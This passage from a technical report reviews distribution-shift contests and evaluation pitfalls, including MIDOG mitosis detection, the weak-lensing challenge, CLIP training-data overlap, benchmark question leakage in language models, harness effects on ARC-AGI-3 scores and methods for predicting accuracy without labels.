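The 2021 model was trained only on human breast cancer from Utrecht, yet it worked nearly as well as its successor on several other human cancers. It failed mainly on the four animal tumours from Vienna, plausibly because of how the Vienna laboratory prepares its slides. Species alone doesn't explain the failures, since the model scored 0.69 on canine tumours from Berlin. The scanner doesn't explain them either, because the bladder cancer slides came from the same type of scanner as the Vienna slides. The newer model was trained on two other Vienna tumours, which would explain much of its improvement.

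Aubreville and colleagues estimated the effect of conditions missing from the training data. F1 was about six points lower for cats than for dogs, and about five points lower for tumours with spindle-shaped cells than for those whose cells form clusters. It was also about five points lower on slides from a new scanner than on slides from the most common scanner in the test. These effects overlap, because one of the two cat tumours also has spindle-shaped cells, and all the slides from the new scanner came from a laboratory that had supplied no training data.

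AI medical, which won in 2021, returned with a similar U-Net and Fourier augmentation and came seventh with a score of 0.659. Only the top two teams beat the organisers' newer model, and neither lead was statistically significant when the organisers compared F1 image by image. That test could easily miss a real difference, because F1 varies widely on images with only a few dividing cells.

Teams could also enter a second track that allowed other public data. AI medical improved to 0.708 there, but the TIA Centre fell to 0.749. The TIA Centre had added an older breast cancer dataset. Aubreville and colleagues suspect that the dataset's annotators had used different criteria for identifying dividing cells, which could explain the lower score.

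The test labels, decided by a majority vote of three pathologists, were uncertain too. After the contest, one of the pathologists relabelled 98 of the cases using a second stain that marks dividing cells, and found 15% more dividing cells. Measured against the new labels, the original majority vote had an F1 of only 0.761. The ranking of the entries hardly changed under the new labels. Many of the disputed cells were borderline, so the winner's F1 of 0.764 doesn't mean that it got a quarter of the clear-cut cells wrong.

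### Beyond the hand-picked regions in 2025

In the first two editions, a pathologist chose test regions with many dividing cells and good image quality. A system that searches a whole slide also has to handle ordinary tissue, folds, blur and cells that only look as if they are dividing. *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 edition, in which the organisers took three regions from nearly every slide: a hotspot chosen as before, a random region, and a difficult region that a pathologist picked for its look-alikes and artefacts. This gave 365 regions from 122 patients, covering 12 tumour types.

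These are the averages over the participating teams:

| Region | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 0.805 | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.685 | 0.638 |
| Difficult | 0.400 | 0.662 | 0.479 |

The detectors found about two thirds of the dividing cells everywhere, but false detections rose from 19.5% of all detections in hotspots to 60% in difficult regions. Aubreville and colleagues report this as a 208% increase in the false positive rate. Part of the increase occurs because difficult regions contain fewer dividing cells. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the dividing cells and makes three false detections in each region. False detections would then make up 18% of its detections in a region with 20 dividing cells, but 46% in a region with five. Counting false detections per square millimetre would show how much the look-alikes contributed.

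A team's F1 in hotspots was also a poor predictor of its F1 in difficult regions. The correlation across teams was 0.36 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.75), but with so few teams, the true correlation could be strong or absent.

The winning team, from the University of Warwick, scored 0.740 with KongNet, a segmentation network that it ran as an ensemble of three models. The runner-up scored 0.722 with a single YOLOv12 detector, which had 20 million parameters compared with KongNet's 381 million. The organisers' baseline, an ordinary detector with no adjustment for the shift, scored 0.688, the same as the tenth-placed team.

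The choice of threshold affected this ranking. A detector gives each candidate cell a confidence score, and the entrant sets the threshold a score must reach to count as a detection. The organisers also calculated a measure that averages recall over thresholds giving between zero and eight false detections per image. By that measure KongNet came 12th of 14, well below the baseline, while the third-placed team came first. KongNet's F1 therefore depends largely on a well-chosen threshold. Choosing one well is an advantage under distribution shift, where a threshold tuned on familiar tissue can easily be wrong, but it doesn't mean that KongNet was better at telling dividing cells from look-alikes.

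Contest papers often credit ensembling and test-time augmentation because the leading teams use them. Aubreville and colleagues tested both directly by switching them off in the submitted code:

| Technique | Teams | Mean gain, all regions | Hotspots | Random regions | Difficult regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling | 6 | 1.5 points | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Test-time augmentation | 4 | 0.3 points | marginal | marginal | marginal |

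Ensembling helped most in the difficult regions, as one would expect if models disagree more on unfamiliar images. However, the organisers compared each ensemble with the average of its members, so an entrant who could identify the best member would gain less from ensembling. The median gain from test-time augmentation was slightly negative, so the four teams' results provide no evidence that it was worth the extra computation.

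### Why the three editions are not comparable

The best F1 was 0.748 in 2021, 0.764 in 2022 and 0.740 in 2025. These figures don't show whether detectors improved, because each edition tested a different shift. The 2021 test had only breast cancer, the 2022 test had ten tumour types, and about two thirds of the 2025 regions were not hotspots. The proportion of dividing cells also changed, which affects F1 even when a detector's behaviour stays the same. Entrants also had different training data.

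The hotspots allow a rougher but fairer comparison. The 2025 organisers reused all 100 hotspots from 2022, with their original labels, and added 22 from two new tumour types. The nine main 2022 entries averaged 0.685 on the original hotspots, and the 2025 entries averaged 0.735 on the enlarged set. This suggests real progress, since one of the added types, human glioblastoma, had the lowest median F1 of any tumour type.

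The progress may come from training data closer to the test rather than from better methods for handling shifts. By 2025, most teams also trained on two large public collections of canine breast cancer and canine mast cell tumours, both among the 12 tumour types in the test. Part of the test was therefore closer to the training data than the 2022 test had been. Scoring the 2022 winner's code on the 2025 regions, before and after retraining it on the newer data, would separate the effects of data and method.

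### The 2025 classification track

In the second track of the 2025 contest, entrants classified dividing cells as normal or atypical. Atypical division can leave cells with the wrong number of chromosomes and is associated with a worse prognosis. Since most dividing cells are normal, the organisers used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

The winners adapted DINOv3, a large network pretrained on natural images, as Balezo, Feki and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Fine-Tuning of DINOv3 Pretrained on Natural Images*. They used LoRA, which trains a small correction to a frozen network, and so changed only about 1.3 million numbers in a model with more than 800 million. They combined this with three measures against the shift:

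1. They recoloured the training images to match the stains of other domains, including slides from outside the contest, and then varied the colours further at random.
2. They gave images from small domains more weight, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_d}$ for a domain with $n_d$ images. An image from a domain of 400 thus counts twice as much as one from a domain of 1,600. They capped the ratio at three.
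3. They increased the penalty for uncertain and wrong predictions relative to easy ones, because atypical cells are rarer and harder to recognise.

The system scored 90.8% on the final test without an ensemble. The next two teams used ensembles and scored 90.1% and 90.0%, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. The second-placed team adapted Virchow2, a network pretrained on pathology slides. Pretraining on slides was evidently not necessary for a top result, but a difference of less than one percentage point doesn't show that pretraining on natural images is better.

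When Balezo and colleagues trained only a last layer on a smaller version of DINOv3, balanced accuracy was 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Their DINOv3 system beat a small ConvNeXt network with all its weights fine-tuned by 1.3 points in cross-validation and by 3.9 points on a separate breast cancer collection. This is consistent with the finding that limited fine-tuning preserves robustness, but the networks also differ in size and design.

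A competing entry shows how misleading a validation set from the training domains can be. In *Ensemble of Pathology Foundation Models for MIDOG 2025 Track 2*, Ochi and Bae (2025) describe an ensemble of three pathology networks and a ConvNeXt. These are the balanced accuracies of the two systems:

| System | Team's own validation data | Preliminary test | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balezo and colleagues, one network | 94.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
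| Ochi and Bae, ensemble | 97.3% | 88.9% | 88.4% |

Ochi and Bae's ensemble came ninth. On the validation data, it had scored almost ten points more than its best member. When the organisers switched off eight other teams' ensembles on the final test, they found that ensembling had added only 1.3 points on average. Ochi and Bae's validation result was too optimistic because they had split their images at random and then chosen the ensemble's weights to maximise accuracy on the same validation images they used for the reported score.

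Their validation data was also misleading about augmentation. Borrowing low-frequency Fourier components from natural images lowered one network's validation accuracy from 85.5% to 84.0%. On the preliminary test, which covered four tumour types including breast cancer, it raised the pathology ensemble's accuracy from 86.8% to 88.4%. The differences are small, but a team relying on its random validation split would have rejected the augmentation.

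### Weak lensing: unseen model universes

In the FAIR Universe weak-lensing challenge, a NeurIPS 2025 competition, the domains are simulated universes. Matter between us and distant galaxies bends their light and slightly distorts their apparent shapes, and astronomers use these distortions to map that matter. Entrants had to use such a map to estimate a universe's total matter density, $\Omega_m$, and a measure of how strongly its matter clumps together, $S_8$, and to state the uncertainty of each estimate.

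Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge*, report that the training data contained 256 maps for each of 101 cosmological models, which are combinations of $\Omega_m$ and $S_8$. For an estimate $\hat\theta$ with stated uncertainty $\hat\sigma$ and true value θ, the score is:

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\theta\in\{\Omega_m,S_8\}}\left[\frac{(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2}{\hat\sigma_i^2}+\log\hat\sigma_i^2+1000\,(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2\right]$$

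A higher score is better. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, the second penalises large stated uncertainties, and the third penalises large errors whatever the stated uncertainty. For a given error, the score is highest when the stated uncertainty matches the size of the error. For example, an estimate that is wrong by 0.02 contributes 6.4 to the score if the stated uncertainty is 0.02, 4.8 if it is 0.01, and 5.8 if it is 0.04.

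The public leaderboard used new maps of the same 101 models. For the final evaluation, the organisers scored the leading entries on 6,000 more maps of those models and, separately, on 4,020 maps of ten models that nobody had trained on. They published both rankings and one for the average:

| Place | Seen models | Unseen models | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cmbagent, 11.703 | Shubhojit, 11.361 | Shubhojit, 11.480 |
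| 2 | Transatlantic Dream Team, 11.654 | Five teams, 10.988 to 11.051 | Transatlantic Dream Team, 11.321 |
| 3 | Shubhojit, 11.599 | | THUML, 11.285 |

Cmbagent led on the seen models but was not among the six best on the unseen ones, where Shubhojit won. Dai and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the 101 seen models. The public leaderboard used the same models, which made overfitting more likely. Shubhojit's lead of 0.31 over the next team is modest in practical terms, because reducing errors and stated uncertainties together by less than 8% is enough to produce it.

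The organisers gave five teams joint second place because ten unseen models are too few to separate them. The rankings were consistent across the 10,000 bootstrap samples they drew, but the bootstrap resampled individual predictions rather than cosmological models, so it couldn't show how the order might change with another ten models. The organisers have generated a test set with 82 unseen models for later use.

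The shift was mild because the ten new models came from the same simulator and the same range of conditions. Entrants mostly had to interpolate between known combinations of two numbers. The results are weak evidence of how the systems would perform on real telescope data, which the simulator may model incorrectly.

Shubhojit's system was a DenseNet, a standard type of image network, trained on randomly flipped maps with fresh noise. Its loss weighted the three terms of the score separately. The Transatlantic Dream Team did more to cover new cosmological models. It generated 100,000 maps from 10,000 models using little compute, used a second network to make them look more like the contest's maps, and pretrained on the result. It placed second on the seen models but only tied for second on the unseen ones. The team had too little time to train the second network fully, and the resulting maps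 still differed slightly from the official ones.

Separate leaderboards made the change of winner visible. ML4CFD, a NeurIPS 2024 contest on predicting airflow, instead made OOD performance one part of a composite score, so good results on the other parts could offset weak OOD performance. The 2021 Shifts Challenge scored its three tasks separately, using R-AUC to assess accuracy and uncertainty together. Teams beat the organisers' baseline in weather forecasting and vehicle motion prediction, but no entry did so in translation.

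### Enzymes and concept shift

Organisers of all these contests would like to know whether a low score comes from unfamiliar inputs or from a change in the relation between input and label. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, propose a way to measure both kinds of shift and apply it to the Novozymes enzyme stability contest, Colored MNIST and PACS.

Earlier measures compare the correct labels for the same input in the training and test domains. Chen and Xia point out that this comparison is not well defined when an input occurs in only one domain. For example, if no training enzyme resembles a test enzyme, the training data do not determine what label the test enzyme would have had in the training domain.

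Their solution is to compare each test input with training inputs near it. They find the cheapest way to move the training inputs onto the test inputs, a problem known as optimal transport, with a small extra term that makes the solution unique. The covariate shift $S_{cov}$ is the total cost of the move. The solution also pairs training inputs $x_S$ with test inputs $x_T$, and the concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of the paired inputs:

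$$S_{cpt}=\mathbb{E}_{(x_S,x_T)}\Big[W_1\big(P_S(Y|x_S),\,P_T(Y|x_T)\big)\Big]$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, which for two definite labels is just the distance between them. The two shifts together limit the test error:

$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_S+L_hL'_\ell\,S_{cov}+L_\ell\,S_{cpt}$$

Here $L_h$ is the maximum rate at which the model's output can change with its input, and $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ are the maximum rates at which the loss can change with the label and the output, respectively.

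This measure can be estimated from labelled samples of both domains, but it doesn't isolate changes in the labelling rule. Suppose the rule is y = 2x everywhere, every training input is 1 and every test input is 3. The covariate shift is 2. The measured concept shift is 4, because the paired labels are 2 and 6, even though the rule is the same. A model that has learned the rule makes no test errors, but the formula's upper bound on its average absolute error is 8.

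A large concept shift between enzyme families could therefore have two explanations. The relation between sequence and stability may really differ, for instance because the same mutation stabilises one protein and weakens another. Or the families may follow the same rule but be so far apart that even the nearest pairs have different stabilities. More varied training data could help a model learn a shared rule, but if the relation itself differs, the model needs labelled examples from the new family.

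### Which methods won where

| Contest | Winning system | Main preparation for the shift |
|---|---|---|
| MIDOG 2021 | U-Net segmentation | Fourier mixing, including unlabelled images from one test scanner |
| MIDOG 2022 | U-Net segmentation followed by a classifier | Altered stains and colours, ensembling |
| MIDOG 2025, detection | KongNet segmentation | Several public training collections, ensembling |
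| MIDOG 2025, classification | DINOv3 with LoRA | Pretraining, altered stains, weighting of domains |
| Weak lensing, unseen models | DenseNet | Random flips, fresh noise, adjustable loss |

No system in the table won through domain-adversarial training, but the MIDOG organisers' adversarial models would have come fifth in 2021 and third in 2022, ahead of most teams, with fairly small networks. The organisers also knew the task well, so careful training may explain these ranks as much as the adversarial technique does.

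All three winning detectors segmented the cells, although entrants only had to locate each cell. Marking the pixels that belong to a cell gives the network more detailed feedback than a single point or a box. But the other segmentation entries in 2025 came seventh, eighth and eleventh, so segmentation did not guarantee success.

A team's experience may explain the detection results as well as any technique does. Warwick's Tissue Image Analytics Centre came second in 2021 and won both later editions, using a different system in 2025. A group that has worked on the same problem for years is probably better at cleaning labels, choosing thresholds and finding faults, but in a table of winning methods, all of those gains appear to come from the network.

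## Checking whether a high score shows generalisation

A system can score well on a supposedly new domain without having generalised to it. Its pretraining data may have covered the domain or even contained the test examples, and much of the score may come from the software around the model. Its answers may also depend on the exact form of the test questions. Leaderboard readers can look for evidence of each of these problems, and anyone planning to use the model elsewhere can ask whether its accuracy there can be predicted without labelled data from the new setting.

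### Copied test images

CLIP's robustness on sketches and artworks may come from such images in its web training data. These may include copies of the test images, or just many other sketches.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested whether copies of test images in the training data explained CLIP's high scores. LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of ImageNet's categories. ImageNet's own training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a near duplicate in the collection, and 35% of those with no similar image there. This difference doesn't prove that copies help, since clear, popular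 drawings may be both easier to recognise and more widely copied.

They therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again:

1. Remove duplicates within the web collection, which leaves about 200 million images, and add ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using a CLIP network to measure similarity.
3. Remove every web image that is more similar to the test image than that one.
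4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what remains.

After step 3, the test images are no closer to CLIP's training data than to ImageNet's. The researchers did this separately for each test set:

| Test set | Web images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
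| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 0.1 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and viewpoints) | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

A network trained only on ImageNet that matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14% on the sketches, based on the usual relation between the two accuracies. CLIP scored about 36 points higher, and removing the most similar images reduced that lead by only five points. Copies and near copies therefore explain a small part of its success.

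### Familiarity with the style

The procedure left millions of other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed very similar dog sketches but kept sketches of cats and cars. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed the whole style instead.

The researchers labelled 19,000 web images and 12,000 test images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Natural images keep the fine texture of the object, while renditions, such as sketches and cartoons, have flat or simplified textures. They then trained classifiers to sort the web collection, using thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the images chosen for each style were correctly classified. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. Using the classifiers, they also found that at least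 6.4% of the images left after the earlier study's removals were renditions.

The table compares CLIP models trained on equal numbers of images. The researchers had also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training data, 57 million images each | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| A random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
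| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. Putting renditions back restored the accuracy (last row), so the filter had not removed anything else that mattered. The drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

The two studies are compatible, since CLIP needed sketches in its training data but not copies of the test sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues overstate their case when they write that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion of OOD generalization", because 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. Training on photographs also helped the networks recognise renditions, as those trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

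The result is also limited to style. CLIP models trained without renditions had about the same effective robustness on unusual photographs as ordinary CLIP models. Nobody removed photographs with odd poses or viewpoints from the training data, so it is unclear whether that robustness also depends on familiarity. All the CLIP models in the study had the same fairly small design.

CLIP's exposure to sketches during training is an advantage for someone who wants to classify sketches, and its score on them is a fair guide to its performance on other sketches. But that score is poor evidence of how well CLIP will perform on a domain that is rare on the web, such as slides from a hospital that has never published any.

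### Test data newer than the model

A common precaution against contamination is to test a model on data that did not exist when it was trained. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) took this precaution when comparing six pretrained forecasting models with four classical statistical methods and three methods trained separately on each dataset. Every forecast started on 1 January 2026, after all six pretrained models had been released, so none of them could have memorised the answers.

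The researchers measured error relative to that of a simple forecast that repeats past values. The table shows how much lower the best pretrained model's average error was than its best rival's. The last column, calculated from the researchers' published errors, also counts the methods trained on each dataset as rivals.

| Data | Reduction against the best classical method | Reduction against the best method without pretraining |
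|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 28.4% | 10.7% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Weather, hourly | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| Air quality, hourly | 12.6% | 0.9% |
| Electricity, hourly | −10.6% | −10.6% |
| Exchange rates, daily | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The pretrained models did best on Wikipedia page views. TimesFM, one of the two main model families in the comparison, was trained mostly on Wikipedia page views, according to its developers, including daily, weekly and monthly counts up to late 2023. By contrast, on the air-quality data (last column), a network trained on that data alone nearly matched the best pretrained model.

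Pretrained models in general might forecast page views well, so Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained models with each other on the same series. TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places higher on average than Chronos models on 1,500 Wikipedia series, but only 0.09 places higher on 754 other series. The difficulty of the series can't explain the larger gap on Wikipedia, since both families forecast the same ones.

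The effect is modest, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association, not a proven mechanism. With only two model families, some other difference between them could make TimesFM better at data with sudden bursts of attention. They also tested whether each dataset's seasonality or noise explained the pattern, but neither did.

A test set from a later period than the training data can show that a model works on new data of a familiar kind, which is what a company forecasting its own web traffic needs to know. Testing whether the model works on an unfamiliar kind of data requires a domain that was absent from pretraining, and few developers disclose enough about their training data to identify one.

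### Leaked test questions

For language models, copies of the test questions are a greater concern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for them in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model several solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input.

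ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8% respectively. A complete match is very unlikely to happen by chance, so these matches are direct evidence that ERNIE's training data contained test questions.

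The researchers then recalculated each model's score over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjusted average is not an estimate of its real ability, because it gives no credit for leaked questions, even those the model could have answered by itself. On OpenBookQA, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. Only 14.6% of the questions had no detected leak, so ERNIE answered about 97% of those correctly, close to its original score. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 86% on the questions without a detected leak, compared with 91% overall.

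ERNIE may be good at these tasks, or it may have memorised more questions than it wrote out. The strict matching rule misses paraphrases and partial copies, so a low leakage rate doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the questions in training. Testing on new questions of the same difficulty would be the best way to separate ability from memory.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports weaker signs of leakage in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer. An automatic judge identified 9 of 63 tasks on which the model stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. But typical vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so this example is less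 convincing than a copied solution.

### The model and the software around it

Even when a test hasn't leaked, its scores reflect the whole system, not just the model. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019, is a good example. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape, or to continue a pattern behind an obstacle. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so a solver can't succeed by learning one rule well. This makes ARC-AGI different from most contests in this report, which change the inputs but keep the same task.

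The ARC Prize contests award money for solving hidden puzzles. According to the organisers' technical report *ARC Prize 2024*, the ARChitects won that year with 53.5%. MindsAI scored 55.5% but was not eligible because it did not publish its code. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that NVARC won the next contest with 24.0%. That contest used the harder puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, so the lower winning score doesn't show a decline.

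Both winning systems used test-time training. For each hidden puzzle, they trained a language model further on the puzzle's worked examples and altered copies of them before answering. NVARC also generated many artificial puzzles to train on beforehand. Test-time training is legitimate because the worked examples are part of the question, but the score reflects the whole procedure, so someone who runs the same language model without the extra training should not expect the same result.

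ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games without instructions, so the system has to find out by trial and error what the goal is and how to reach it. To play, a model needs a harness, which is software that describes the game to the model and passes on its moves. The harness also keeps, shortens or drops parts of the context, which is the record of earlier events that the model can take into account.

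In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the same model on the same day:

| Harness | Score of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every provider | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context management designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The model was the same, so the 37-point difference must come from the harness and its settings. The foundation treats the standard score as the basis for comparing models. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's standard score would credit Astra with the effect of OpenAI's software.

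That doesn't invalidate the higher score. Any system that works for a long time needs to manage its context, and a customer who uses OpenAI's version benefits from it. For that customer, 99.9% may be more relevant, while 62.7% is more relevant to someone who plans to put the model into other software. Running several models with equally capable context management would show how much of Astra's result depends on Astra. Neither score measures how well the system would do at work unlike these games.

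### Changed problems

A model may also score well because of details of the test that are unrelated to the skill being measured. Changing those details and retesting the model checks for this directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats a comparison on 89 programming tasks, using versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

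Both models may have overfitted to the originals, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. A model known not to have trained on the originals would be a useful control. If it scored equally well on both versions, difficulty could not explain the other models' lower scores on the changed tasks.

Testing every model on many changed problems takes a lot of work, so it would help to know beforehand which right answers are fragile. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition to predict this. It builds on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a series of contests in which models solve olympiad-level problems. Entrants receive a problem X, a model M that solves it and a type of change Δ. They have to give one of two answers:

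$$S(X,M,\Delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } M \text{ fails on most changed versions of } X\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The organisers need many changed versions with known answers, so mathematicians turn each problem into a template. One problem is to find the length of a certain segment, given the three sides of a triangle. Its template replaces the three numbers with variables and includes a short program that computes the answer from them. Other changes reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typing errors. Some remove a necessary condition, so the right response is to notice that the problem has no solution.

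The organisers list examples in which such changes caused large losses:

| Model | Change | Accuracy on the original problem | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Reworded | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 | Variables or entities renamed | 60% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | No solution | 100% | 10% |

These are selected examples for single problems, so they don't show how often such losses occur. All the figures are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be due to chance. The last row also tests a different skill, since a model that solves problems well can still be bad at recognising impossible ones.

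Entrants may use anything they can measure inside the model, such as its weights, its activations and the probabilities it gives to each word. The organisers plan to use 150 training problems and 30 hidden test problems. Each test problem will be paired with at least eight models, making about 240 test cases. The organisers run each entry offline on their own machines and rank entries by the share of test cases they classify correctly.

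Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that reads the model's internal state at the end of the problem was right in 58.4% of cases (±7.5 points), hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right in 69.2% (±10.1 points). The model's confidence therefore seems to help predict whether an answer is fragile, but far too weakly to replace testing. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

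Even a very good entry would be of limited use at first, because every type of model in the hidden test also occurs in the public validation data. The contest therefore tests predictions about new problems but not about new kinds of model. Someone choosing a model today learns more by changing a sample of their own problems and retesting the model. A large drop in accuracy is a reason not to rely on the original score, provided the new versions are no harder. Steady accuracy shows only that the model can cope with the kinds of change they tried.

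### Predicting accuracy without labels

A user who has only unlabelled data from a new site has no direct way to measure a model's accuracy there. Of the ten methods for predicting it that Yu and colleagues tested in *ODP-Bench*, two of the better ones work as follows:

- **Average thresholded confidence** starts with labelled data from the training domain. If the model is right on 80% of it, the method finds the confidence level that 80% of the predictions exceed. If only 65% of the predictions on the new data exceed that level, it predicts an accuracy of 65%.
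- **Agreement** compares the answers of several models. In many cases, models that agree less with each other on the new data are also less accurate there.

Most of the methods produce a score that should rise with accuracy instead of an estimate of the accuracy itself. The benchmark therefore measures whether a method puts models in the right order. If $d_i$ is the difference between model i's predicted rank and its true rank, and there are n models, Spearman's rank correlation is:

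$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

ρ is 1 for a perfect order, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Yu and colleagues count a method as effective on a dataset if ρ is above 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | Thresholded confidence, ρ | Agreement, ρ | Effective methods out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | Artificial corruption, strongest level | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
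| NICO++ | New settings | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| DomainNet | New drawing styles | 0.84 | 0.43 | 2 |
| FMoW | Later satellite images, other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | New camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |

The table only partly supports Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the methods handle artificial corruptions better than natural shifts. Nine methods work on the natural photographs of NICO++, but only four work on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easy because its concept shift is small.

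The failures are more serious than the average suggests, because they occur where a warning would be most useful. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most blond people in the training photographs are women. Models learn to associate blond hair with women, so they confidently classify blond men as not blond, and a method that relies on confidence can't detect the mistake. On the slides from a new hospital, ranking the models by agreement put them partly in reverse order, which could happen if the less accurate models made the same mistakes.

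Methods that rank models can help a user decide which to test first, but even a perfect ranking doesn't show that the best model is good enough to use or safe to deploy. For example, if three models score 40%, 45% and 50% at a new site, a method that orders them correctly gets ρ = 1.

Son and colleagues measured how unfamiliar the images and category names in 33 datasets were compared with ImageNet, without using the labels of individual images. The average of the two measures had a correlation of −0.76 with the results of CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet, on those datasets. The image measure alone had a correlation of only −0.10, so a network can do badly on images that this measure rates as familiar. Son and colleagues used the same 33 datasets to find that the average worked best, so it might predict results less well on others.

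A user could apply such a measure to decide at which sites to label a random sample first.
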